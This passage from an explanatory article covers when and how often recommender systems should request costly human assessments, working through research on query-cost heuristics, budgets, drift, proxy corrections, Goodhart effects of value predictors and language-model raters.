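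The formula is designed for the worst case, so it can give too many questions when the operator already has some information. For the reader ratings in the last section, at 10 units each, it gives about 45. But the operator in that example already had a rough estimate of the gap between the articles, and with that estimate the net gain is highest at 11 or 12 ratings.

### When to stop

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to request assessments for a while and then stop for good. If the app doesn't ask on one showing, it starts the next with the same information and one fewer showing left. An answer is then worth less, so if asking wasn't worthwhile on the previous showing, it isn't worthwhile on this one either.

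Finding the best stopping point exactly is impractical. The number of situations that a planner has to consider grows with *n*<sup>2*K*</sup> for *K* articles, so two articles and 10,000 showings already give about 10<sup>16</sup>. Judging one question at a time stops too early, as the last section showed. The researchers therefore propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many answers in a row the learner would need before the second-best article could catch up with the best:

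m̂ = 2 × ((T + 1) × gap)², rounded up to a whole number and at least 1

Here *T* is the number of answers about an article and the gap is how far its average lies behind the leader's. The learner uses the article with the smallest result. The square is there because the total of *m* random answers typically strays from its expected value by about √*m*, so a deficit twice as large takes four times as many answers to make up. The learner then asks only if

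c × m̂ < α × (expected regret from choosing the current leader for good)

where *α* is a setting that the operator can tune.

Suppose the leading article averages 0.6 and the other averages 0.5 after 19 answers. Then *m̂* is 2 × (20 × 0.1)², or 8. At a query cost of 2, getting enough answers to change which article leads would cost about 16. If the app's current estimates imply an average loss of 0.024 per showing from committing now, and *α* is 1, the app should ask when 10,000 showings remain, because 16 is less than 0.024 × 10,000 = 240. It should stop when 500 remain, because 16 is more than 0.024 × 500 = 12.

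In simulations with 10,000 steps, this rule did not quite beat the best rival at either query cost tested (2 or 50). Its advantage was consistency, since two of the rivals ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. In a further test with six options, the rule did slightly better than asking a preset number of questions and was much less sensitive to its setting.

### Asking only where there is a choice

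In a longer sequence, some questions are pointless even if they cost little. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't improve a player's moves. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a learner should never query states it can't avoid. An app that opens every session with the same daily summary needn't ask about the summary to decide what to show next, though its editors may have other reasons to ask.

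Schulze and Evans illustrate the rule with two simple worlds. In Late Fork, the learner goes through the same steps every time and has a choice only at the end, so only the final step is worth asking about. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each option leads to a different series of rewards, so every step is worth asking about. A choice between two guitar courses is an early fork, because the value of each course depends on all its lessons. The app can also learn where each choice leads without paying for assessments, by recording what users open next, and use this to choose better questions.

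Krueger and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm on problems of this sort. One estimates the value of information for each action separately. The other simulates many possible worlds and picks a single number of queries to use for every action. The first did better in a world with many unavoidable steps because it did not query them. The second did better in a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, where the first earned more reward but made too many queries. When queries in the chain were expensive, never querying did remarkably well. The researchers think this was because the task was hard and the learner started with overly optimistic beliefs. They caution that the experiments do not rigorously rank the algorithms.

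### Planning by simulation

A more ambitious approach is to plan ahead by simulating how the learner would use each answer. Schulze and Evans adapted an existing algorithm, BAMCP, which uses Monte-Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. At each step, the algorithm samples a plausible world from its current probability distribution over worlds and simulates a possible future in it, including possible queries and how the answers would change that distribution. It repeats this many times, concentrating on the most promising branches, and takes the action with the best average result. With unlimited simulations, it would find the best possible strategy.

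In practice BAMCP asked far too few questions. A question is worth asking only if the learner uses the answer many times afterwards, but BAMCP's simulations make little use of what they have learned beyond the steps it plans carefully. Even after one option had given a large reward ten times out of ten, a simulated learner was just as likely to choose the other. The simulations therefore undervalued questions, so BAMCP didn't ask them and never got the real data that would have improved its simulations.

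The new version, BAMCP++, gives each simulation a simple learner that trains on the simulated answers and uses them in later steps. The algorithm also now averages several simulations before deciding which branches to pursue, so that one unlucky run doesn't rule out a question.

The researchers first tested BAMCP++ on two options that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5. With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ usually earned about as much as a learner that knew the better option from the start but still made three queries. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With only 12 trials, the best strategy still includes a query, but BAMCP++ often missed this, because a query is worth its cost over so few trials only if the learner makes almost no mistakes afterwards.

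They then compared it with the mind-changing cost heuristic and with a much simpler rule, under which the learner queries each action the first *N* times it takes it. The table shows average total reward after query costs for 25 randomly generated worlds and for the longer version of each fork.

| Task | BAMCP++ | First N times | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
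| Late Fork, 30 rounds | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 rounds | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 rounds | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 rounds | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The simple rule performed best on every fork task with 50 rounds, and BAMCP++ performed worst on the hardest of them. That task required planning 250 steps ahead with the same 200,000 simulations per decision as the easier ones. A recommender would have to plan much further ahead and choose among thousands of items. Even at 200,000 simulations per decision, a million showings would require 200 billion simulations.

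Schulze and Evans say the simple rule did well partly because the rewards in these tests were all about equally noisy, so one value of *N* suited every action. If readers agreed about recipes but disagreed sharply about political columns, an operator would need to ask many more questions about the columns. The operator could do that by choosing a separate *N* for each type of content, which would take far less computation than simulating the future.

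### Working within a budget

These methods need a query cost in the same unit as user value. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) consider this unrealistic for recommenders because there is no clear way to quantify users' annoyance at being asked. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, they limit the number of questions instead.

They prove that, with *A* items and a budget of *B* questions, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *n*√(*A*/*B*). A better algorithm therefore wouldn't remove the *n*/√*m* term from the earlier formula. Balancing this loss against the cost of the questions multiplies the best number of questions by the cube root of *A*, so a thousand unrelated items would justify about 63,000 questions in a million showings instead of 6,300.

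If every showing is alike, any schedule for using the budget can be matched by one that uses it all at the start. Asking whenever the budget allows also works well when users arrive at random and the budget doesn't depend on who they are. Otherwise it can fail completely. Suppose an app's daily quota of questions resets at midnight and morning readers use it up by noon. If evening readers want different articles, the app will never learn which ones. In a similar example, Efroni and colleagues show that regret can be at least a quarter of the number of showings.

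Their remedy, confidence-budget matching, is to ask only if the uncertainty about the chosen item is large compared with 1/√*B*. In a simple bandit problem, this means reserving an equal share of the budget for each item. With 1,000 questions and 20 articles, the app would stop asking about an article once it had 50 answers. A recommender that serves different groups would reserve a share for each combination of group and article. In longer sequences, the researchers find that asking one question per session gives the same worst-case growth in regret as asking about every item.

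### One question at a random moment

Spreading the questions out is another way to avoid missing the evening readers. In *Contextual Pandora's Box*, Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues (2022) study a search problem in which someone pays to look inside boxes and keeps the best thing found. Their solution includes a general method for reducing how much feedback a learner buys. The method divides time into intervals of *k* rounds and pays for feedback in only one randomly chosen round per interval.

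If a learner that saw everything would have a regret of *r*(*n*) after *n* rounds, the economical version has a regret of at most

k × r(n/k) + cn/k

For the learners in the paper, *r*(*n*) grows with √*n*. Ignoring constants again, the best interval is (2*c*)<sup>2/3</sup>*n*<sup>1/3</sup>. With a million showings and *c* = 1, the app asks one question every 159 showings, or 6,300 in total. The early burst needs the same number, because either way the accuracy depends on how many answers the app collects.

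When nothing changes, spreading the questions out increases the loss from mistakes, because the app has fewer answers to use during the early showings. With 6,300 answers, that loss is about 12,600 units if they all come at the start and about twice that if they arrive evenly. However, spreading them out lets the app sample every part of the period.

Atsidakou and colleagues allow the values in the boxes to vary from round to round, but they assume that the observed features always predict a key figure for each box in the same way. Their guarantee would cover an app whose evening readers differ from its morning readers in those features, but not one whose readers have grown tired of alarming news while still looking the same in the data.

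### Asking when the model is unsure

Random timing doesn't take the recommender's uncertainty into account. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) request expert feedback whenever the entropy of the learner's policy exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the learner spreads its choices. If it picks each of three articles a third of the time, the entropy is about 1.10. If it picks one 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is about 0.39. A threshold of 0.8 would trigger a request only in the first case.

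On three standard datasets for assigning labels, this method beat the alternatives while consulting the expert on less than 30% of the steps. The experts were simulated, and each gave correct advice with a fixed probability. More accurate experts sometimes made results worse. With one algorithm, average regret rose from about 101 when the expert was right 20% of the time to 140 when it was right 80%. Seraj and colleagues suggest that following accurate advice can stop a learner from exploring enough.

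The learner in these tests received its ordinary reward at every step and used the expert as an extra, so the results don't show how the rule would work where rewards are hidden. Asking thirty percent of the time would also interrupt users far too often. More basically, entropy doesn't measure how much an answer would help. Two equally good articles can keep entropy high forever, though it makes no difference which one the app shows. When the app is confidently wrong, entropy is low and the rule never requests an assessment.

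### Choosing whom to ask

Operators can often choose whom to ask as well as when to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), a simulated system recommends conferences to a doctoral student who wants relevant papers. Each of the three conferences has its own mix of applied, benchmark and theory papers. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. The only penalty for asking is that the system makes no recommendation that day.

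The professors differ in reliability. One answers at random, one is almost always right, and one is in between. The most reliable professor isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose the relevance scores are 8 for applied papers, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory. One conference then averages 6.6 and another 5.6. If applied papers scored only 6, the second conference would be slightly better, 5.2 to 5.0. A perfectly reliable professor would rank the types in the same order in both cases, so her answers couldn't show which conference is better. A less reliable one makes more mistakes when two types have close scores, so the frequency of his mistakes indicates the size of the gap. For example, he might prefer applied papers to benchmarks 82% of the time if the gap is 3 points and 62% if it is 1 point.

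Freedman and colleagues' algorithm plans ahead by simulation, much as BAMCP++ does. Over 1,000 steps it earned more reward than methods that explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose its professor than when one was assigned at random.

Part of the advantage over the methods that stopped may come from access to a better professor rather than from better timing. Those methods always used the middle professor, whose answers in this experiment were nearly random. With the paper's settings, he would prefer the better type only about 50.7% of the time when the gap was 3 points. In a second experiment, on choosing between COVID-19 vaccines, a method that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average, although it failed to identify the best vaccine.

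Their algorithm also asked occasional questions throughout, which seems to contradict the argument for stopping. This is probably partly because each recommendation revealed what type of paper the conference had supplied, whereas Krueger and colleagues' argument assumes that the learner finds out nothing between questions. Information that arrives between questions can make it worthwhile to ask again, even after stopping seemed right. Recommenders usually receive such information, because clicks continue to arrive whether or not anybody asks.

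### When answers are not always for sale

In all these schedules, the learner can get an answer whenever it pays for one. But in practice, users may ignore the question, and an operator may have to recruit a panel weeks before it can ask anything. Parisi and colleagues use a more general model, the monitored Markov decision process, in which a separate "monitor" determines whether the learner sees each reward. Whether the monitor reveals a reward can depend on earlier actions, such as pushing the button in the corridor.

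Their exploration rule counts how often the learner has tried each combination of action and monitoring in each situation, then divides the logarithm of the time elapsed by the smallest count. If the result exceeds a threshold, the learner tries the least-tried combination. Otherwise, it does what looks best. With a threshold of 1, it would have tried every combination in every situation at least about 7 times by step 1,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000. Exploration becomes very rare but never stops, and the rule needs no estimate of the horizon.

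Some rewards may never be visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human supervisors who are never available in the evening. The paper's algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about any it has never seen. It learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' method in more than four dozen tests.

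Assuming the worst is sensible for a robot that might break something, but a recommender that did so would stop showing new authors and items popular with people who never answer surveys, because it would lack evidence about them. The model also assumes that the monitor reveals either the true reward or nothing. Survey answers violate this assumption if satisfied users respond more often or people tap without thinking.

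### If tastes or content drift

The advice to ask early and then stop assumes that the value of each article stays the same. But readers tire of topics, news stories go out of date and writers change their style. Suppose the gap in value between two articles shifts after every showing by a small random amount with standard deviation *δ*. If *δ* is 0.0001, the gap typically moves by 0.01 over 10,000 showings and by 0.1 over a million. An app that stopped asking after 6,300 answers would have an error of about 0.013 at that point, and nearly eight times as much by the end of a million showings.

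Now suppose the app asks once every *k* showings for as long as it runs. Old answers have gone stale, so it should rely on only the latest *w* of them. Using more answers reduces the noise, which is about 1/√*w*, but lets in more drift, which is about *δ*√(*wk*). The two are equal when *w* = 1/(*δ*√*k*), which leaves an error of about √*δ* × *k*<sup>1/4</sup>. Ignoring constants once more:

cost per showing = c/k + √δ × k<sup>1/4</sup>

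This is smallest when *k* = (4*c*)<sup>4/5</sup>/*δ*<sup>2/5</sup>. With *c* = 1 and *δ* = 0.0001, the app should ask about once in every 121 showings and rely on roughly the last 900 answers. It can also begin with a burst of 900 questions instead of waiting for that many answers to accumulate. The table gives the approximate total cost of three schedules over a million showings.

| Schedule | Questions | Cost if tastes are fixed | Cost if tastes drift |
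|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of 6,300, then none | 6,300 | 18,900 | 74,400 |
| One in 121 throughout | 8,300 | 30,300 | 45,600 |
| Burst of 900, then one in 121 | 9,200 | 25,100 | 42,300 |

Compared with stopping, the mixed schedule, which keeps asking, costs 6,200 more if tastes are fixed and saves 32,100 if they drift at this rate. It is the better choice if the operator thinks the chance of such drift is more than about 16%. Stopping is reasonable if very little changes, as might be true of an audio guide to a museum. If the gap moved by only about 0.013 over the million showings, losses from mistakes after an early burst would be about a fifth higher than with no drift.

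New content has a similar effect. Each new article starts with no answers, so "early" refers to the age of the article, not the app, and a news service that publishes every day always has some articles at an early stage. An article that will disappear tomorrow leaves little time to use the answers, so it justifies few questions unless the answers also provide information about similar articles.

An operator that can guess its traffic to within a factor of two loses little by not knowing the exact horizon. If it plans for a million showings and gets only half a million, its 6,300 questions lead to a total cost about 6% above the minimum. If it gets two million, the excess is about 5%.

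### If answers arrive late

Krueger and colleagues also assume that each answer arrives at once. If answers take a day, a rule of asking until confident goes wrong, because the app keeps sending questions while it waits. At 10,000 showings a day, it could send 10,000 questions before the first reply came back.

The operator can prevent this by asking in batches. Suppose it sends enough questions on the first day to get 500 answers, then waits. Those answers narrow the error to about 0.045. If the true gap is 0.2, the choice is clear, and the operator has avoided sending the other 5,800 questions in the burst. If the gap is only 0.02, the operator will need more batches, but with a gap that small, showing the wrong article for another day loses at most 200 units.

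Delay also makes answers out of date. At the drift rate in the table, a delay of one day raises the loss from mistakes by about 4%, and ten days raises it by about 38%. A next-day questionnaire that produces more considered answers could easily be worth the 4% increase, but a panel that takes weeks to report is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether long articles are worth promoting.

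The advantage of asking the next day is that the operator can first look at the whole session and choose the items whose value is hardest to guess from what the user did. In active reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner must decide whether to ask before it observes what happens next.

### A practical schedule

The best schedule for most recommenders is therefore many questions at the start, a small permanent sample, and extra questions after a change. The initial questions should go out in batches and stop early for any choice that is already clear.

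The permanent sample should be random, so that it also covers cases where the app's confident predictions are wrong. Choosing a random moment in each interval prevents the quota from going to the same morning readers every day, and reserving part of the quota for each important group keeps infrequent visitors represented. Some questions should accompany articles the app would not otherwise have shown, since answers about the current favourite can't reveal that a rejected article has improved.

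The operator can also use the sample to detect changes in average value. With 10,000 showings a day and one answer per 121 showings, the app gets about 580 answers a week, enough to measure average value to within about 0.04. A sudden fall of 0.2 would be clear within a week, but a fall of 0.05 would not. After detecting a change, the operator should run another burst on the affected items and give less weight to older answers. It can do this without waiting for the sample to show a change if it causes the change itself, for example by launching a new ranking model, or expects one, as with an election.

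The rates in these examples are probably too high for surveys of ordinary users. At Kuaishou's response rate of under 2%, getting one answer in every 121 showings would require a question on more than 40% of them. That many interruptions would make the true cost of an answer much higher than 1. At a cost of 10, the same formula gives an initial burst of about 360 answers, then one answer in every 760 showings. At a 2% response rate, that still requires a question on about 6.6% of showings, compared with about 0.5% at Kuaishou. An operator with so few answers has to pay some people to respond, accept slower learning, or use each answer to learn about many items.

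## Combining cheap signals with scarce human assessments

An operator can learn more from each answer by combining it with the cheap signals already being collected. In most of the schedules above, the learner received no information about a showing unless the operator paid for an answer, but a working recommender always records something, such as a click or the minutes watched. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls learning under these conditions semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner receives the true reward on a few occasions and cheaper information on all of them, and it has to perform well even when nobody checks.

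An operator that relies on a value predictor has to keep collecting human assessments, because as the recommender improves, it starts to show items unlike the ones people have already assessed. Comparisons between items may stay useful for longer than scores, since people can become stricter scorers as the recommendations get better.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict considered judgements from hasty ones. One of their examples is a student looking for video lectures, who would rather have recommendations based on the verdict of someone who had checked each lecture's sources than on clicks and likes. One such verdict could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford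 researchers. The researchers therefore planned to collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict the slow ones.

The researchers found no dataset that recorded both kinds of judgement by the same person on the same question, so they made one. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In the estimation task, they gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another (for example, that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg) without looking anything up. In the politics task, they gave the probability that a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and they could search the web. On estimation questions, people had 15 seconds for a quick answer, which they could revise over the next minute and again over a final three minutes. The limits for politics were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

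Evans and colleagues then hid most of the slow judgements from the training data and measured how well several methods predicted other slow judgements held out for testing. The table gives each method's average squared error (lower is better).

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgements | Estimation, 3% of them | Politics, all slow judgements | Politics, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling everyone's answers to a question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
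| Matrix factorisation, a standard recommender method | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On the estimation task, the best method's predictions of a person's slow answer were typically off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow judgements, the typical error was about 33 points, so quick judgements preserved roughly two thirds of the improvement. This is mildly encouraging for the strategy, but the full improvement was only about 6 points.

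The researchers blamed their dataset for these results. Extra time changed people's answers less than they had hoped, which left little for a model to learn. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so it was hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise, and the pooling method did as well as any other, even though it ignored who had answered. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models to learn much from the wording. The test was harder than a recommender's task in one respect, because the models usually weren't given the person's own quick answer to the question, whereas a recommender always has a record of whether the user clicked.

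In a third task, closer to recommendation, the team asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part for the data to be usable.

### Correcting a cheap estimate

An operator can benefit from a value predictor without assuming it is accurate. Suppose the operator wants to know the average value of an article over 10,000 showings to readers, and the predictor puts it at 0.60. The operator asks 100 of those readers, chosen at random, to rate the article's value, and their answers average 0.45. The predictor's average for the same 100 readers was 0.55, which is 0.10 too high, so the operator subtracts 0.10 from 0.60 and estimates the overall average at 0.50.

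corrected estimate = average proxy score over all showings + average of (human assessment − proxy score) over the assessed showings

The human answers alone would have given 0.45. The corrected figure is higher because, judging by the predictor, the 100 readers were slightly harder to please than the rest.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average, however biased the predictor is. If the predictor overstated every score by a further 0.3, the first term would rise by 0.3 and the second would fall by 0.3. But the correction can only bring the estimate into line with what people report, so the result will still be too high if satisfied readers answer more often.

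### How much the proxy saves

A poor predictor doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it can add noise. The remedy is to give the proxy a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human average − λ × (proxy average on assessed showings − proxy average on all showings)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, show how to choose the weight. Suppose human assessments and proxy scores both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is ρ, and the app has so many proxy scores that it knows their overall average almost exactly. Each assessment, once adjusted for its proxy score, then has a variance of

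1 + λ² − 2ρλ

This is smallest when λ = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ², so the operator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many assessments for the same precision. The table shows how many unaided assessments give the same precision as 1,000 corrected ones.

| Correlation (ρ) | With the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,040 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 710 |
| 0.6 | 1,560 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 2,780 | 2,500 |
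| 0.9 | 5,260 | 5,000 |

If a proxy's correlation is below 0.5, using it with a weight of 1 makes the estimate worse than ignoring it. With the best weight, a proxy never makes the estimate worse, but a weak one, such as the platform's survey predictions with a correlation of about 0.2, saves very few human assessments.

The benefit is somewhat smaller when proxy scores are limited. If the app had scores for only 10,000 showings in total, 1,000 assessments at a correlation of 0.6 would give an estimate about as precise as 1,480 assessments without the proxy. This hardly matters for most recommenders, because they can score every showing.

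The saving is even smaller when the operator also chooses how many questions to ask. In the previous section's example with a million showings and a query cost of 1, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the best number of questions from 6,300 to about 5,400 and reduces the total cost by 14%. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the total cost by 3%.

When judging one article, the correlation that matters is between predictions and assessments across that article's readers. A predictor may rank articles well and still fail to predict which readers will like a particular one. Conversely, a model that predicts only how generously each reader rates can't compare articles, but it can detect that an article reached unusually generous readers, and the correction adjusts for that.

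Operators don't know the correlation in advance, and estimating it from the same few assessments is risky. With ten assessments, even a useless proxy will appear to explain about 11% of the variance on average. An operator that trusts this figure will overestimate how precise its estimates are and may settle on the wrong article. Ma and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a cautious upper limit on the variance that the proxy leaves unexplained.

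A predictor can also look too accurate if the operator tests it on answers it was trained on. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) retrain their predictor repeatedly but use each new result to correct only predictions made before it arrived, after which the result can be added to the training data. Their predictor fills in missing entries in a table of language models and test questions, much as a recommender does for users and items.

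### Where to ask

Operators should concentrate human assessments where the predictor's errors vary most, because assessing items at random wastes effort where the errors are easy to correct. If the predictor overstates the value of every recipe by exactly 0.2, a few assessments are enough to reveal this. If its scores for political columns are sometimes 0.5 too high and sometimes 0.5 too low, the operator needs many assessments to estimate the average error.

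Suppose recipes and political columns each make up half of the items shown in an app's feed. The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on recipes and 0.5 on columns. Dividing 600 assessments in proportion to these figures, with 100 for recipes and 500 for columns, gives the most precise estimate of the feed's average value. An even split would need about 870 assessments to match that precision.

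*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to single showings. Once a showing has a proxy score, the algorithm randomly decides whether to request a human assessment, with a higher probability where the predicted error is larger. The rule depends on the average squared error, so the algorithm also requests more assessments where the proxy is consistently biased, unless the operator has already removed that bias.

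Unequal sampling requires weights, just as unequal response rates do. Suppose an app has 1,000 doubtful showings, where the predictor gives 0.5 and the truth is 0.2, and 9,000 others, where it correctly gives 0.6. The true average is 0.56, and the predictor's is 0.59. The operator collects answers for 10% of the doubtful showings and 1% of the rest, which produces 100 answers and 90 answers. The plain average of the 190 differences between prediction and answer is 0.16, and subtracting it from 0.59 gives an estimate of 0.43, which is too low. If each answer from a doubtful showing counts as 10 and each of the others as 100, the average difference is 0.03 and the estimate is 0.56.

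Each time it shows an item, the operator must therefore record the probability that it would ask for an assessment, and that probability must never be zero. It must also get answers from the people it asks. Ao and colleagues assume that the operator controls which answers are missing, as it can with paid raters. With one-tap surveys, users can ignore the question, so the operator loses that control.

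### Tests of these methods

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, put the corrected estimate into an optimistic bandit algorithm. The proxy makes each option's estimate more precise, so the bonus for uncertainty shrinks faster and the algorithm tries worse options less often. They prove that, under bell-curve assumptions and with enough proxy scores, their main bound on regret is never worse than the best possible without a proxy, and that it improves as the correlation between proxy and reward rises. In one simulation, the algorithm had less regret than the version without proxies even though the best of five options had the lowest average proxy score.

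Ao and colleagues also prove that an operator can't reliably choose from proxy scores alone if the proxy may favour some options over others, for the same reason as in the retweet example, where two different worlds produced identical logs. More proxy scores would only make the operator more confident in a choice that could be wrong. When human assessments are available, their algorithm keeps comparing the leading option with its closest rival until it can identify the better one at the chosen level of confidence.

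| Method | Cheap signal | Outcome treated as true | Data | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Model using features of viewers and videos | Share of the video watched | Kuaishou video logs | Regret fell roughly in line with an average ρ² of 0.07 |
| Ao and colleagues | Simulated judge | Simulated human verdict | Synthetic | 48–50% lower cost than assessing at a fixed rate |
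| Ma and colleagues | Language models and a conventional predictor | Result of a price offer | Car-loan records | Up to 61% shorter experiments |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | Predicted test scores | Actual test scores | Language-model benchmarks | Up to 46% fewer evaluations |

Only Ji and colleagues used recommendation data. In their test, an algorithm chose among 20 videos, and the "true" reward was an engagement signal it received every time it showed one. The test shows that the correction works on real viewing data, but not that it reduces the need for human assessments or finds videos people value. An average ρ² of 0.07 would make 1,000 assessments only as informative as about 1,080 without the correction. Ma and colleagues discuss recommendation as a motivating example, but the outcome to be predicted is again clicks or watch time.

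The synthetic results also need careful interpretation. When Ao and colleagues' simulation relied on the judge alone, it never identified the best option. This is puzzling because the simulated judge had the same bias towards every option, which should not have changed their order. The failure may be due more to the stopping rule than to the judge's bias.

### When the value predictor becomes the target

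The corrected estimate measures the average value of past showings. A recommender also uses its value predictor to choose what to show next, which makes the predictor a proxy under optimisation and therefore subject to Goodhart's law.

Suppose all the candidates for a slot are equally good and the predictor's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The app shows whichever candidate has the highest predicted value.

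| Candidates | Average overstatement for a random item | Average overstatement for the top item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.97 |

The overstatement comes entirely from selection. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that, for errors of this general kind, it grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. This growth is slow, but a better search for high scores never removes the overstatement. As with engagement scores, a few very large errors, or creators who learn what gets rewarded, can do much more damage.

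Measures of average accuracy can fail to show that a predictor chooses badly. Suppose a predictor scores 9,999 articles exactly right but gives the highest score to one worthless article. It is almost perfectly accurate on average, yet it puts the worst article first every time. Ma and Zhao prove that a very inaccurate predictor can also make perfect choices, as long as it puts the items in the right order.

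An operator can't detect the problem from predicted values either. A new ranking built to maximise predicted satisfaction will beat the old one on predicted satisfaction whether or not users are better off. Ma and Zhao recommend using predictions freely to choose what to try, but basing every conclusion on real evaluations. In a case they construct, a system that treats its own predictions as measurements confirms the wrong choice with certainty, without a single real evaluation.

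### Assessing the items at the top

To find out how much the predictor overstates the items it selects, the operator has to ask about those items. Suppose it collects 400 assessments of random candidates and 400 of top-ranked ones:

| | Predicted value | Assessed value |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-ranked items | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The predictor looks perfect on the random sample, but the other assessments show that it overrates the items it selects by 0.18. Users still get 0.12 more from the ranking than from random candidates, but the operator expected 0.30 more. If the operator retrains the predictor on the new answers, the overrated items will fall in the ranking and others will replace them. Some of these will be overrated too, so one round of checking isn't enough.

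Checking top-ranked items also takes far fewer assessments than checking random items for rare errors. Suppose 1% of items are badly overrated and always outscore the rest. In a pool of 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated and so takes the top spot. To show with 95% confidence that the top item is a bad choice in no more than 5% of pools, an operator could check the top item from 59 pools and find no failures. With random items, it would need about 5,800 checks without a failure. Both figures assume that each check is correct, so an operator relying on single readers would need more. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of check needs substantially fewer evaluations in the worst case.

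Surveys attached to recommendations already have this advantage, because users mostly see items that the ranking put near the top. But they test only the ranking that was running when people answered. Ma and Zhao treat a check's result as expired once the operator retrains the model or the mix of candidates changes. Surveys of displayed items also can't reveal good items that the predictor ranked too low to be shown. One of Ma and Zhao's checks addresses this by comparing the top item with a fresh random candidate. If the random one is often clearly better, the predictor is missing good items.

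A predictor that passes such checks can save a great deal of human effort, depending on the operator's goal. Ma and Zhao show that predictions can't replace evaluations when the goal is to prove which of 20 unrelated articles is best, because each article needs its own evidence. The corrected estimate still helps here, since it uses evaluations of every article and adds the proxy only to reduce noise. If the operator wants something good enough and 1% of items qualify, random search takes 100 evaluations on average to find one. A reliable predictor could screen thousands of items so that people need to check only one or two.

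Ma and Zhao tested screening on three design tasks in machine learning, none of which used recommendation data. They report that it cut the cost of confirmed results by a factor of 25 when the cost of training and checking was spread over many results, and by a factor of 14 for a project that needed only 100. Given enough evaluations, their check of top choices had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well each predictor performed in use. The correlation for a standard measure of accuracy was as low as 0.33.

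### Language models as raters

A language model can rate items for a fraction of what a person would cost, and some models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models on 1,994 items that three people had each rated. The ratings from 36 models correlated strongly with the human ratings, but only 27 models reached human-level agreement. The two measures differ because a model that always scores one point too low can correlate perfectly with people without ever agreeing with them.

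Agreement between a model and people on a test set isn't enough reason to stop collecting human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a model can agree with people while rating a different quality. It recommends keeping a planned sample of human ratings as the standard and using the model's ratings as supporting data, with the number of each depending on how well the model predicts people's answers. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), model ratings corrected against a human sample are more precise than human ratings alone only in some conditions.

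Using several language models doesn't remove the need for human checks, because the models may make the same mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a correction method with language-model judges that were all biased upwards, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's error guarantees held each time because they depended on random human checks. With worse judges, the method only saves fewer human ratings.

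A further difficulty is that users can disagree about an article's value without any of them being mistaken. The people in *Judge's Verdict* mostly agreed with one another, so there was a common answer for a model to learn. But if 60 of 100 readers value an article about jazz and 40 don't, a model that reads only the article must give it the same score for every reader. It will be wrong about at least 40 of them, and its score will have no correlation with the differences between them. The correction would therefore save no assessments when estimating that article's average value. Such a model is more useful for estimating the average value of a whole feed, where some articles are better than others for nearly everyone.

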